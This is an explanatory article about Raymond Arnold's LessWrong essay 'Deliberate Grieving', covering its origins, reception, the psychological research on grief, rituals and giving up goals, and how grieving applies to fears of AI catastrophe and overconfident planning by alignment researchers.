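# Raemon's "Deliberate Grieving" and coping with a bleak AI outlook

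## Where the essay came from and how it was received

Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon, posted the essay *Deliberate Grieving* on the internet forum LessWrong on 30 May 2022. He treats grieving as a skill people can practise. Deliberate grieving means noticing that you are clinging to something that is gone or impossible, and grieving for it on purpose so that you can see your situation accurately and plan from there. The loss may be a friend or a relationship, but Arnold also includes principles, hopes and a favourite design for a web page. The process consists of a long "orientation", in which you work out exactly what is gone, and a usually quicker "catharsis", in which the loss sinks in and you can let go.

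LessWrong is, by its own description, a forum and community for improving human reasoning and decision-making. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded it in March 2009 and started it with posts from an older group blog, according to a history on the EA Forum, a neighbouring site. Its members write a great deal about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent ruin of humanity's future. They use "AI doom", or "doom", to mean an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and a person's p(doom) is the probability they give it. Arnold has been an organiser in this community since 2011 and is on the team that runs the site, according to LessWrong's staff page. Arnold's first project there was the Secular Solstice, a ceremony that groups in many countries now hold in their own versions.

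The essay contains no argument about AI. Its link to the subject comes from an opening line about a planned series, the month it appeared, and what Arnold wrote later.

### Valentine on rehearsing an absence

Arnold credits an older LessWrong essay, Valentine's *The art of grieving well* (2015), as a starting point. It compares grieving to getting to know a city. A newcomer knows only the stretch of street outside the door, then wanders and discovers that the coffee shop is just around the corner from a restaurant. The city begins to feel smaller because the newcomer now expects what is actually there. Valentine thinks people who grieve become familiar with an absence in the same way. Besides thinking "this person is gone", they picture sending the person a funny photo or watching a show together, and add to each picture the pain of knowing that it will never happen again. They repeat this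 until the pain is familiar and a little smaller.

For Valentine, grieving is how it feels to change one's emotional sense of what is true to something worse. People resist the change because it can feel like moving into a worse world, although they already live in that world. Valentine reads denial, anger and bargaining, the first three of the popular "stages of grief", as ways to put off the update, and compares them to what people do after dropping something heavy on a foot. In denial they attend to anything except the foot, in anger they clutch it and yell, and in bargaining they rush about with bandages. A student who spends every hour on a project that cannot be ready on time may be doing something similar, working frantically to avoid looking at the coming failure.

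Valentine's example is a marriage that ended in 2014. A friend had warned that there might be two griefs, one for the relationship and one for the future the couple had hoped for. The second came suddenly on public transport, as images of children, holidays and travel. This kind of grief, for something that never existed, matters most to a person mourning humanity's prospects. Unlike Arnold's essay, Valentine's makes the connection to AI explicit. Valentine argues that if a species has good reason to fear human-level AI and does not stop to work out what to do about it, it has not understood how easily things could go wrong.

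Readers in 2015 raised two points that apply equally to Arnold. ScottL objected that avoidance is a natural part of coping with a death, and quoted bereavement research on people's need for periods of respite before they can fully take in the loss. On that view, avoidance is a mistake only when it goes on too long. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, brought in appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from how people evaluate events. According to the passage Sotala quoted, people feel sad when they judge that something they desire is certainly lost and can't be recovered, and the passivity of sadness keeps them from wasting effort on protest. Anger suits situations that a person can still change. This supports Valentine's view of what sadness is for, but only when the loss is certain. When it isn't, passivity could make someone miss a chance to act.

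### Grieving as a way to get along with housemates

Arnold came to the subject through quarrels at home about COVID-19. In *Coordination Skills I Wish I Had For the Pandemic*, an earlier post in a series on coordination, Arnold recalls trying to negotiate everything with housemates, and that all of them were exhausted within two months. Discussions that should have been simple became too painful to start. The house had defaulted to total lockdown largely because the rule was easy to understand. When a housemate suggested estimating the danger in a spreadsheet, Arnold agreed in principle but was too stressed to do it.

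The post is a list of abilities that would have helped, such as knowing what one values and making estimates whose confidence matches their accuracy. Grieving is on the list because people who hold on to something that no longer exists make bad plans, since their picture of the world still includes it. They also make bad negotiating partners, because everyone else has to find the least bad option while working around a wish that nobody can grant. As Arnold puts it, "My clinging becomes their problem". A person might have to grieve, for example, the idea that all of their friends and roommates can live together happily.

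*Deliberate Grieving* repeats much of this passage almost word for word and adds a case from Arnold's life. Members of Arnold's quarantine bubble, a group who had agreed to mix only with one another, did things that Arnold found hurtful, and months later Arnold was still waking up in tears about once a week. At first Arnold thought an apology was missing. After several weeks of rumination, Arnold wanted something more specific, which was for respected elders of the community to interview everyone, decide what had gone wrong, and have their finding count in the wider social circle. Even a verdict against Arnold would have settled the matter. But hardly anyone was respected by all sides, a proper hearing would have taken a lot of time, and the world was reeling from a pandemic. While talking it over with a friend, Arnold realized that this kind of justice was not available and was not going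 to be, then cried and felt relieved.

The losses that Arnold grieves most often are much smaller and come from work. A team prefers another layout for the website, or doesn't care for a decision procedure that Arnold likes. Arnold's way may be better and still not be worth the hours it would take to win the argument. Because getting it might still be possible, giving it up is a matter of judgement. Arnold admits in both texts that it is often unclear when to grieve and when to fight for something, and neither text gives a rule for deciding.

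### The dispute over the word

Before finishing the essay, Arnold asked readers whether "grieving" was the right name. The word stretches ordinary usage, and Arnold wanted a vocabulary for coordination that many people could pick up without learning jargon. "Letting go" was plainer and also described what negotiators have to do, which is to give up a thing or an aim, with or without grief.

Some readers preferred the term "letting go". One said they let go of things all the time without grieving, often because they had grieved for that whole category of thing long before. Another suggested "relinquish", because grieving is an emotional process that takes time, whereas relinquishing is a single decision to stop striving for an outcome. Logan Strohl, a fellow LessWrong writer, argued against "letting go" in a Facebook discussion that *Deliberate Grieving* reproduces. Strohl observed that people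 who talk about letting go tend not to distinguish it from giving up. "Grieving" may puzzle them, but it won't mislead them in that way, because a griever remains aware of the thing's value while learning to live without it. Arnold found this persuasive and also objected to the tone of "letting go", which implies that the problem lies with the person who clings and leaves out that the thing was worth having.

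John Wentworth, another regular writer on the site, proposed ruthlessness as a "sometimes-workable substitute" for grieving. His example was a thousand-year-old lich king in the fantasy serial *Mother of Learning*, who realises that he is inside a simulation and that the heroes are probably there to extract information from him. Within seconds, the lich king destroys his own soul in an attempt to take them with him. He sees that he cannot win, chooses what matters most, and gives up the rest. Wentworth granted that "grieving" conveys how hard this is for most people, but suggested that much of what people do when they must trade one sacred value against another is performance. He suggested that someone who cultivates a cold-hearted identity can perform a different role and make the choice without the drama. He attributed the harshest part of this argument to an "Inner Villain".

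Arnold replied that a group does best with some people who practise ruthlessness and some who grieve, each keeping the other in check. That is sensible advice for a group, but it doesn't tell an individual which to be. Arnold could have given the better answer that ruthlessness might replace the tears, but only after somebody has worked out what to be ruthless about. The lich king knows at once what he has lost and what he still wants. Arnold needed weeks to discover that the missing thing was a hearing before elders, not an apology, and being colder would not have helped him find that out. Wentworth's point is stronger for the small griefs at work, where the loss is usually obvious and people only have to admit it.

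### Publication in the spring of 2022

The essay appeared about two months after the mood on the forum suddenly darkened. Ruben Bloom, a colleague of Arnold's on the LessWrong team, described the change that April in *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*. In the space of two weeks, Yudkowsky had published an extremely pessimistic post, known as "Death With Dignity", and several laboratories had released impressive new AI systems. People were calling for alarm, changing careers and submitting many more posts about AI. Bloom advised them to form their own views, to avoid rash action, and to expect that coming to terms with the situation might take weeks, months or longer.

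In the comments on Bloom's post, one lay reader complained that many people on the site were telling them death was coming, and that they lacked the tools to judge whether this was true. Another commenter thought the typical view on LessWrong had moved from "pretty worried" to "pessimistic", which they took to mean a probability of disaster above 0.4, but had not gone as far as Yudkowsky's near-certainty. This was one person's impression, but it fits Bloom's own warning that there was no broad consensus about p(doom).

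Arnold opened by announcing that the essay was the first of several, whose final subject would be grief for a world that "might (or, might not) be doomed". Readers that May would probably have assumed the threat was AI, but the essay never uses the term, and after the first line it mentions existential risk only twice. Arnold first lists, among several upheavals of the previous year, the question of how to relate to existential risk and whether there was an obligation to work harder to prevent it. A few paragraphs later, Arnold describes a private solstice ceremony that loosened some of the grief about community and "x-risk". The experiences behind the essay date from 2020 and 2021, before Yudkowsky's post, so the mood of that spring may explain how people read the essay better than why Arnold wrote it.

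### Reception

LessWrong's moderators curated the essay, which means they recommended it to the whole readership. In the curation notice, a moderator wrote that grieving well is about handling the difference between reality as it is and reality as one wishes it were, which makes it part of the regular practice of rationality. The moderator added that the essay was not the entire answer and mentioned the related problem of how to work hard on something that will very probably fail. Arnold belongs to the same small team, so the endorsement did not come from an outsider.

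Readers' votes were favourable too. The essay's karma, the site's running vote score, was 173 in May 2024 and 191 in December 2025, according to the lists of linked posts beneath *The art of grieving well*, which had 109 at the later date. In the comments, one reader warned about disenfranchised grief, which other people do not recognise as grief, leaving the griever alone with it. Another had stopped playing down disappointments and now thought of them as "baby grief". Four or five people thanked Arnold privately, more than for any other Arnold post, as far as Arnold could recall. That is decent evidence that the essay mattered to a few readers, though people it did not help had no reason to write. Arnold later added that the essay somewhat oversold the method for major losses.

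The essay later came up for the LessWrong Review, a yearly vote on which posts have proved valuable, held at least a year after they are published. Under the rules in *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, the December 2023 announcement, a post needed two preliminary votes to reach a discussion phase and at least one written review to reach the final ballot. Voters could rate a post 1 for "good", 4 for "quite important" or 9 for a crucial piece of intellectual progress. These ratings used 1, 10 and 45 points, and if a voter used more than 500 points, all their votes were scaled down in proportion.

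According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (February 2024), 579 of the 5,330 posts from 2022 received a nomination, 363 went on to the discussion phase and 168 reached the final vote, in which 333 people took part. *Deliberate Grieving* is number 90 in a list that starts at 0, so it came 91st of the 161 posts with a positive score, outside the top 50 that the site features.

That puts the essay among the top 2 per cent of the year's posts and slightly below the middle of the finalists. Both figures are weak evidence of how well it was received. Of the 363 posts in the discussion phase, 195 dropped out because nobody reviewed them, and the rules encouraged authors to review their own work, as Arnold did. The 333 voters cast 5,007 votes, about 30 per finalist on average, so a difference of ten or twenty places in the middle of the table may mean little. Posts about AI took the first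 seven places, but "Staring into the abyss as a core life skill" came eighth, so voters were willing to reward an essay about a habit of mind, and competition from AI posts probably doesn't explain the middling rank. Voters were also judging intellectual importance, and they could find the essay sound and useful without thinking it a large advance, or rate it highly without having tried the method.

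Other people had meanwhile made the connection to AI that Arnold's text leaves implicit. "Mental Health and the Alignment Problem", a collection of resources posted on LessWrong in May 2023, links to *Deliberate Grieving* along with Valentine's essay and Bloom's guide.

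## How to grieve on purpose, and whether it works

### The five steps

In the first step of the procedure in *Deliberate Grieving*, you feel annoyed, frustrated, afraid or defensive, but haven't noticed that grieving would be the right move. There is nothing to do yet, though it helps to know which feelings to watch for. In the quarantine dispute, Arnold was at this step after recovering from the immediate stress, while still waking up in tears.

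In step two, you notice a slight discomfort, realise that you are annoyed or afraid because you are clinging to something, and get a sinking feeling that the thing no longer makes sense. In step three, you decide that it is time to grieve. Arnold often flinches at this point and thinks "do I have to?". Both steps are hard to find in the story of the dispute. Arnold knew that something hurt and saw after a while that nobody was going to apologise, but had no procedure to follow, because the idea of grieving for something abstract came from this episode.

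Step four is orientation, or "tracing the contours". You ask what you are clinging to and what the world is like, until both answers are clear. Arnold first had to discover that the missing thing was a hearing before respected elders, and then check whether one was possible. One suitable person was more or less available, but the other members of the bubble would have had to agree to a hearing, and the wider social circle had little reason to follow one household's quarrel.

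Catharsis, step five, came during the talk with a friend, when Arnold saw all this at once. It didn't heal everything, but Arnold could think about what to do next. Arnold usually has one such moment when a loss matters a great deal, and afterward the feeling of not being ready is gone. Smaller losses may fade during orientation.

Orientation takes the most effort because people often don't know what they have lost. Sometimes the loss becomes clear once they pay attention, and sometimes they have to reason it out. Orientation took months or years for the largest changes in Arnold's life, including leaving a relationship and rethinking a decade's commitment to "community", and knowing that grief would help did little to speed it up. Arnold would reflect hard for a couple of weeks, become exhausted, and then need a month or two away from the subject.

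Orientation can also end with the discovery that the thing is real, important and worth keeping. Noticing that you are clinging gives you only a suspicion that the thing is gone, and clinging to something you have lost may feel much like clinging to something you are about to lose. Arnold emphasized this more in a later list of personal losses, *Things I've Grieved* (2024). For each item, Arnold had first tried to judge whether grief was needed or whether some clever third option would save everything. Arnold worried that readers would take the list as advice to get over things quickly, and warned that people who rush to let go can end up "subtly broken".

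A person may have to repeat the last two steps, since a single loss usually has many parts. Arnold might grieve for many aspects of a friendship and then, months later, come across another that still hurts.

Grieving a lost design decision at work is quite different. When colleagues preferred another layout for the website, it was clear what Arnold had lost. Arnold only had to admit that the argument was not worth having, and that a team suffers if its members keep second-guessing whoever is in charge of a project. Another time, Arnold was aggravated that the team handled one of its policies according to the mood of the day, and wanted a consistent procedure, whatever it was. While orienting to that loss, Arnold concluded that consistency mattered less than it had seemed to, which left less to grieve.

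### Amendments

One reader of the essay, who already practised something similar, thought of the long first part of the process as "admitting" and only the second as "grieving". Arnold replied that you first have to work out which thing you need to admit. In the quarantine dispute, most of the effort had gone into finding it, whereas at work more had gone into admitting it. The reader then suggested dividing the process into three stages, called orient, admit and grieve.

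The same reader found what to grieve by asking "what do I least want to admit?", or what one most wishes were untrue or most fears is true. The next step is to admit that it is true, that it might be, or just that one is afraid of it. This is more practical than Arnold's advice to trace contours because it shows people where to look. But what a person most fears may be false, so it is safer to admit only to being afraid until there is some evidence that the fear is true.

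Arnold also compared grieving to Focusing, psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin's technique. A person with a vague sense that something is wrong tries out descriptions of it until one fits, and the right description often brings sudden relief. Orientation is like the search for a description, and catharsis is like the relief. Arnold isn't very good at Focusing, but has found that asking "what might I have to grieve?" helps identify the trouble.

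Another reader was reminded of radical acceptance, the skill, taught in dialectical behaviour therapy, of fully acknowledging reality without approving of it, and suggested that grieving may be one way to get there. That seems right, though Arnold's method also includes investigating whether there is anything to accept.

The reader who warned about disenfranchised grief was talking about losses that are secret, taboo or hard to explain. Strangers will comfort someone whose relative has died, but few will comfort someone who has lost their idea of community. Arnold later found that talking to people who already knew the situation helped, which suggests a partial remedy. They could help work out what was lost, and there was something powerful in having them witness it.

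### How the method fared for its author

When Arnold began to plan the essay, the method had worked well so far. Arnold had worked through about three medium-sized griefs in a row, with roughly a week of effort each, and had started on two or three major ones. Friends' deaths and past break-ups had not been especially hard, so Arnold expected the same method to work on the major griefs within a few months. While writing, Arnold realised that the major griefs were still going on, and rewrote much of the draft.

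Some months after publication, Arnold posted a correction. The major griefs had taken more than a year, and Arnold was only just beginning to feel "okay". Nothing in the essay was false, but its tone made the two-part process sound like a solid basis for handling grief of any size. Arnold now thought that people could work through a major loss somewhat deliberately, but that the process was messy and followed no schedule, and admitted to not really knowing what to do about that.

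Ritual seemed to help most. At the end of 2021, Arnold and a few close friends held a private solstice ceremony and sat by a fire for about an hour, mostly in silence. They deliberately left out the return to the light that usually ends public solstice ceremonies. Afterward, Arnold felt that about a third of the heaviness had gone. A second ceremony, in December 2022, removed most of the rest. A year later, Arnold still felt mostly fine and had not needed a ceremony that winter, which suggested that the rituals had worked and had not merely become a habit. Arnold's lesson was to "lean even harder into grieving rituals".

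The lasting improvement is more convincing evidence that the rituals helped than a single evening's relief. But a year passed between the ceremonies, and people often feel better after a year. Arnold was also talking to friends and reflecting on the losses during that time, so we can't tell from one person's history how much the rituals contributed.

### Research on working through grief

Psychologists have long debated a stronger claim than Arnold's, the "grief work" hypothesis, which holds that bereaved people must confront their feelings about a death to adjust to it. Zech, Rimé and Pennebaker observe that most laypeople and professionals accept this, and mention Margaret Stroebe and Wolfgang Stroebe among the dissenters. In 1991, the Stroebes reported on 30 widows and 30 widowers they had followed over time. Widows who avoided confronting their loss were no more depressed than those who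 had worked through it, but widowers who did the grief work adjusted better than those who did not.

*Does disclosure of emotions facilitate recovery from bereavement?* (Stroebe, Stroebe and colleagues, 2002) reported two further prospective studies. For one, according to Science News' *Good Grief*, the researchers contacted 105 widows and 23 widowers about three months after their spouses died. They found no evidence that people adjusted better if they talked about the loss or disclosed their emotions.

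*Grief processing and deliberate grief avoidance* (Bonanno, Papa and colleagues, 2005) compared bereaved spouses and parents in the United States and China at 4 and 18 months after the death. The review *Resilience in Cancer Patients* gives the samples as 68 Americans and 78 Chinese. Among the Americans, both processing the grief and deliberately avoiding it predicted poor long-term adjustment. That doesn't prove that either is harmful, because people who suffer more may think about the loss more and try harder not to.

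Many people don't need a method for grieving. *Resilience to loss and chronic grief* (2002) followed 205 people from several years before the death of a spouse until 18 months after it. Resilience was the most frequent pattern, and "common grief", which people might expect to be normal, was relatively infrequent. This is strong evidence that not everyone has to grieve deliberately. It is weaker evidence against Arnold's advice, because he recommends deliberate grieving to people who notice that they are clinging, and they may well be a minority.

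Arnold needed a month or two off after a couple of weeks of reflection, a pattern that fits the research better than continuous effort would. In Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut's dual process model, bereaved people face stress from the loss itself, such as visiting the grave, and stress from rebuilding daily life, such as taking over the dead person's chores. *Influence of loss- and restoration-oriented stressors on grief in times of COVID-19* describes people adapting by moving back and forth between the two over a long period, sometimes confronting a stress and sometimes avoiding it.

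Avoiding grief does seem to become a problem eventually. *From loss to disorder* (2024) found that avoidance in the first six months after a bereavement did not appear to increase symptoms of prolonged grief disorder in the short term, but people who were still avoiding their grief after 6 to 12 months were more likely to have symptoms later. The same timetable may not hold for a lost friendship or a lost hope.

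A harder problem for Arnold's method is telling orientation from rumination. Arnold describes the weeks spent on the quarantine dispute as "ruminating", and those weeks ended in an insight, but someone else's might not. *Prolonged grief symptoms and lingering attachment predict approach behavior toward the deceased* (2025) discusses earlier work by Eisma and Lenferink on bereaved adults. About a third of their sample were likely both to dwell on the dead person, through yearning and rumination, and to avoid reminders that the person was gone. This group had more symptoms of prolonged grief than groups less prone to both. So someone can think about a loss constantly without facing it. By that standard, orientation is going well if you are getting clearer about what is gone rather than dwelling on what you wish were still there.

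### Research on rituals

Arnold's essay includes a ritual much smaller than the solstice. A friend had relied on an unusually kind and competent doctor who, over a couple of years, became impatient and stopped listening. After deciding to leave the doctor, the friend lit a candle, thought through the good memories one by one, blew the candle out and went on with her day.

The best-known experiments on whether such acts work are in Norton and Gino's *Rituals Alleviate Grieving for Loved Ones, Lovers, and Lotteries* (2014). In a pilot study of 76 people, most of the rituals people recalled were private and improvised, like the candle. One person had washed a dead man's car every week, as he used to do. In the first experiment, 247 people recruited online wrote about a death or the end of a relationship, and some were also asked to describe a ritual they had performed afterwards. Those who described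 a ritual averaged 2.12 on a five-point scale of grief, against 2.37 for the others, a small difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Nobody performed a ritual during this experiment, so it measures only the effect of remembering one.

In the other two experiments, Norton and Gino created a loss in the laboratory. Students wrote about what they would do with $200, then watched one person in the room win it. In the second experiment, with 109 participants, some students drew their feelings, sprinkled salt on the drawing, tore it up and counted to ten five times. The rest only made a drawing. On a seven-point scale, grief about the lottery averaged 2.95 after the ritual and 4.07 without it, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. People who didn't believe in rituals benefited as much as people who did. Participants also reported feeling more in control after the ritual, which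 Norton and Gino think is why it helped.

The third experiment, with 172 people, is relevant to Arnold's hour by the fire because it tested silence on its own. Students who performed the ritual averaged 2.72, compared with 3.54 for those who sat in silence and 3.66 for those who only read that people often perform rituals after a loss. Silence alone had no measurable effect, but Arnold's silence was part of a ceremony with friends and a purpose. Norton and Gino conclude that an act must be both performed and called a ritual to help, but they never asked anyone to do the salt and tearing steps without the label, so they can't tell whether the label mattered.

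Even if these results are accurate, they concern only mild disappointment within minutes of losing a lottery. The data also warrant caution. The Harvard Crimson reported that an 18-month Harvard Business School investigation found that Gino had committed academic misconduct. GBH News' *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake-up call* (2025) reports that Gino became the first Harvard professor to lose tenure after accusations of falsifying data in four studies. The grief paper is not one of the four. Gino denies wrongdoing and sued.

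Gino and Norton later wrote a paper with others on rituals and anxiety. In *Living #53* (2023), an entry on the website Many Co-Authors, Juliana Schroeder describes an audit that found unexplained issues in the data for two of that paper's studies, after which all the authors asked the journal to retract it. The co-authors agreed that Gino had not collected the data for one of those studies, and none of them said that she had collected it for the other. This doesn't show that the grief experiments are wrong, but they need independent replication, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The proposed mechanism is also uncertain. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* reviews several failures to replicate related findings about what people do when they feel a loss of control.

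Studies of therapy involve real bereavement but provide little evidence about the effect of ritual itself. *Ritual in Therapy for Prolonged Grief* (Wojtkowiak et al., 2021) reviews 22 studies of treatments that included rituals such as lighting a candle or burning a letter. Patients' symptoms improved significantly in 19 of them, but only one study measured the effect of the ritual separately from the rest of the treatment. Evidence on funerals is mixed. *Are Mediators of Grief Reactions Better Predictors Than Risk Factors?* cites two pre-pandemic studies that found no significant relation between satisfaction with the funeral and grief, and one from the pandemic in which people who rated the funeral higher had fewer symptoms. For someone in Arnold's position, a ritual takes little effort and may help, but the research gives no good estimate of how much.

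### Research on giving up goals

Many of Arnold's examples are closer to abandoned goals than to bereavements. Carsten Wrosch and colleagues, who have studied how people respond when a goal becomes unattainable, distinguish the capacity to disengage (withdraw effort and commitment) from the capacity to reengage (find and pursue something else). *The interpersonal benefits of goal adjustment capacities* defines both as dimensions of personality. Disengagement is supposed to spare people repeated failure and free their resources, and reengagement is supposed to give life meaning, according to the comparison of theories in *Individual differences in goal adjustment* (2024).

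Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025) combined 1,421 effects from 235 studies in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*. Their results are correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Distress and other ill-being | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | −0.12 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Reengagement | −0.21 | 0.26 |

People who disengage from goals more easily are slightly less distressed, but no happier. The correlation with distress is −0.12, which accounts for 1 to 2 per cent of the differences between people. They also make less progress towards their goals. People who readily take up new goals do better on both counts. An earlier meta-analysis of 7,241 people also found that reengagement correlated more strongly with wellbeing (0.19) than disengagement did (0.08). Riddell and colleagues rate the overall evidence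 as low to moderate in quality, because many studies measured everything at one time, results varied widely, and studies with weak results may have gone unpublished.

Riddell and colleagues report that several theorists expect people to suffer if they stop pursuing a goal but remain attached to it in their thoughts. This supports what Arnold says about clinging and suggests that merely giving way in an argument is not enough. However, the five steps end with catharsis and leave out the search for a new goal, which has the stronger link to wellbeing. A replacement may also make letting go easier. *You have to let go sometimes* (2022) describes an experiment with unsolvable anagrams in which people high in optimism and self-mastery gave up sooner if another task was available. Arnold's friend might have found it easier to hold a funeral for the old doctor after finding a new one.

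Most of this work can't show that grieving is a skill. Most of the data on disengagement and reengagement come from Wrosch's questionnaire, in which people report how they usually react, so it detects differences between people. Someone who lets go easily may have been calmer to begin with. The 1991 study of widows and widowers and the comparison of Americans and Chinese have the same limitation, because they followed people over time without assigning anyone to grieve in a particular way. Norton and Gino's laboratory experiments did assign people to act differently, but they tested a single exercise, not whether people improve with practice.

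Research on mental contrasting, in which people imagine a wish fulfilled and then the obstacles to it, comes closest to evidence for a trainable technique. Across six studies with 1,440 participants, Riddell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 (plausible range 0.04 to 0.58) between doing this exercise and taking up new goals. The exercise resembles orientation in that both compare a wish with reality, but the studies didn't test Arnold's most ambitious claim, that practice on small losses prepares people for large ones. To test it, researchers would have to teach the method to some people and not others, then follow both groups until they faced a large loss. So far the only test is Arnold's own experience, in which three medium griefs in quick succession did not keep the major ones from taking more than a year.

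## Grieving a loss that may not happen

Arnold's griefs were mostly for things already out of reach, such as a relationship that had ended and a hearing that nobody was going to hold. An AI catastrophe hasn't happened, and people may still be able to prevent it. If you grieve for humanity's future as though it were gone, you may stop doing work that could help save it, but if you refuse to grieve for anything, you may keep working on a plan that has no chance. *Deliberate Grieving* has no rule for choosing between grieving and fighting. That matters little for a web page layout, where either mistake does little harm, but both mistakes are serious when humanity's survival is at stake.

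### What is already gone

One item in *Things I've Grieved* is the hope of living in a small, cute village and ignoring the existential risk that threatens it. Arnold looked for a "third option" before grieving for anything on that list. In this case, a third option might be to move to the village and work on the risk from there, but the quiet life Arnold gave up included not thinking about the danger.

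A person can lose their peace of mind whether or not the catastrophe happens. Someone who takes even a 10 per cent risk seriously may no longer be able to ignore it with a clear conscience. They can grieve for their old peace of mind now, even though the village may survive.

Ruben Bloom is in a similar position as a parent. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), Bloom writes about having had a daughter the year before and being unable to promise her a flourishing life, or even an adolescence. Bloom has certainly lost the ability to make that promise, and would have lost it even at a much lower p(doom). But the daughter's future is only at risk, and people can still try to protect it.

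Bloom also mourns a future in which people would live for thousands of years. One reader asked whether that future had ever been likely, since it requires the same technological progress that could cause extinction. If extinction was always the default, the reader argued, that future was a mirage. A person can still grieve for it, because Arnold's definition includes things that never existed.

Several of Arnold's other losses were ideas about what would work. In 2017 he imagined a particular kind of rationalist community in Berkeley, of people who shared LessWrong's interest in better reasoning. In 2020 he thought groups should solve their coordination problems through detailed, nuanced discussion. He later gave more weight to simplifying people's dealings with one another so they would have less to discuss. Long before anyone knows how AI will turn out, a person can learn from experience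 that an idea like this has failed.

Arnold also grieved over how many problems need only a capable, dedicated person to solve them. There are too few such people, and anyone who takes on one problem leaves another unsolved. A person who decides to work on AI risk definitely loses the chance to solve other problems, even if the work succeeds.

Arnold lost the village partly because of what he wanted from his own life, so another person who knows the same facts might reasonably keep it. He had decided that morality would never require him to be a hero, then found that no lasting way of life suited him unless he tried to be one. One reader replied that wanting to be a hero is dangerous, because heroes need villains and often destroy imperfect but necessary things. The reader thought that nobody can fix the world, but that it can be a nice place to live.

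### Nine failed plans

People can also hold on to an assumption because their plan would fail without it. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024) begins with Yudkowsky's complaint that when someone questions an assumption behind a plan for dealing with AI, the plan's supporters may answer that humanity is doomed if the assumption is false, so they might as well treat it as true. Worse, they may convince themselves that the assumption was never doubtful.

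Arnold saw something similar while testing a planning exercise based on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Players normally learn the rules by moving things around, but Arnold asked people to write out a complete plan for a level before touching anything, give a probability for each step, and try to succeed on the first attempt. If they didn't know how part of the level worked, they had to make two or three guesses.

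Three fairly young alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, tried it in separate sessions. Two were new to the game and the third had played a little. Each eventually reached a level that looked basically impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. They said they didn't really believe the assumption, then gave it a probability of about 70 per cent. When the plan failed, they did the same with a second doubtful assumption and then a third, and failed both times. One lowered the probability to 60 per cent on a later attempt.

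If the forecasts had been well calibrated, about 70 per cent of such assumptions would have been true. The chance of nine failures in a row would have been 0.3 to the ninth power, or about 2 in 100,000, if the forecasts were independent. The single forecast of 60 per cent raises this to nearly 3 in 100,000. But one person's three attempts at the same level are not independent, because the same misunderstanding can ruin all of them. If each person's attempts count as a single forecast, the chance is 0.3 cubed, or 2.7 per cent. These three people were still probably overconfident, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be if all nine forecasts were independent.

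Arnold's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group and saw similar results, including people who were 90 per cent sure of plans that failed. A later group, which mixed younger and more experienced people in AI safety, did better. Several of them leaned towards pessimism. One produced a correct plan on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low probability. A third, whom Arnold calls Bob, failed three times after giving about 50 per cent each time. That alone is not a sign of overconfidence, since someone whose plans had even odds would fail three times running one time in eight. Even so, Bob came away shaken, having expected surprises but not the ones he got.

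Arnold had no control group, so it is unclear whether experience, pessimism or luck helped the later group. The game is also artificial. Its levels are meant to be counterintuitive, which makes them harder than many real problems, but they always have a solution and players find out at once whether they have succeeded. The exercise also forbids the trial and error that most scientists rely on, because Arnold thinks alignment researchers may not be able to rely on it either. He argued in 2024 that there was no direct evidence that productive work on existing systems would apply to an AI far more capable than people.

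The participants' explanations reveal more than their scores. They said they wouldn't normally think the assumption likely, but that the level was impossible without it. They then gave the assumption a probability high enough to justify going ahead. Giving an honest number would have meant admitting that they had no plan.

Arnold suggests that researchers list the assumptions their work depends on, ask what they would do if the central ones were wrong, and grieve for any that turn out to have been illusions. He also has more hope for people who have worked on several kinds of problems, learn from mentors with different views, and have thought through everything that must go right for their research to matter. He offers all this as a best guess. The exercise provides evidence of wishful thinking, but it did not test whether grief cures it, because no participant grieved for an assumption and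 then made a new forecast.

### Two projects

A hypothetical example shows what grieving for an assumption could change. A researcher can choose between two projects. Project A is worth 10 if a certain assumption is true and 0 if it is false. Project B is worth 3 either way.

| Chance that the assumption is true | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 3 |
| 40% | 4 | 3 |
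| 10% | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the researcher has spent years on A and gives the assumption a 70 per cent chance of being true, when an honest estimate would be 10 per cent. A then looks more than twice as good as B but is actually a third as good. The two projects are equally good at 30 per cent, so a rough estimate is enough if it is honest about whether the chance is above or below that. If the researcher can't bear to give up A, any estimate below 30 per cent will be unwelcome. Grieving for the assumption makes it easier to accept the lower number and switch, though someone with no attachment to A could switch without grieving.

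The example also shows when Yudkowsky's opponents would be right. If humanity were doomed whenever the assumption was false, neither A nor B would help in that case. A would then be the better choice if the assumption had any chance of being true, and the researcher might as well act as if it were true. So the disagreement is about whether other work would still help if the assumption were false, and a researcher who never asks that can't know that A is the only hope.

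### Grieving too early

The researcher can also make the opposite mistake and treat a likely failure as certain, which is no more accurate than hoping it away. If the researcher's honest estimate is that the assumption has a 40 per cent chance of holding, A is the better project. But someone who has already mourned the assumption and treats it as hopeless will choose B and give up a quarter of the expected value.

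Bloom describes feeling pulled towards this mistake. Research on ambiguity aversion suggests that people may prefer a certain bad outcome to an uncertain one that is less bad. Bloom thinks this tempts people to raise their p(doom) so they can feel certain. Complete pessimism also protects them from disappointment, because a bad development hurts more when they still have hope. Depression may add to the effect, since expecting doom can make people depressed and depressed people tend to make gloomier predictions.

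A loss that may not happen is a problem for Arnold's method, in which a moment of relief often marks the end of grieving. The relief may come from seeing the truth, but it may also come from escaping uncertainty. Feeling better after crying over humanity's end isn't evidence that humanity will end. People need to settle that question with evidence before the catharsis, or at least return to it afterward. They may even cling to their gloom. Arnold's list includes giving up the idea that it was useful to feel old and cynical.

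Bloom leaves some room for hope, asking whether the chance that things go well is 3 or 5 per cent and admitting to not knowing enough to rule it out. In the comments, one person put the chance that everyone dies at 90 to 95 per cent but said that nine-to-one odds feel a lot like certainty. Another defended a figure above 99 per cent on the current course, and a third thought the arguments came nowhere near supporting it. A fourth couldn't understand any figure above 80 per cent for an event that has never happened, with no physical law or expert consensus to go by. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *dying with whimsy*, worried that talking about doom as nearly certain is counterproductive.

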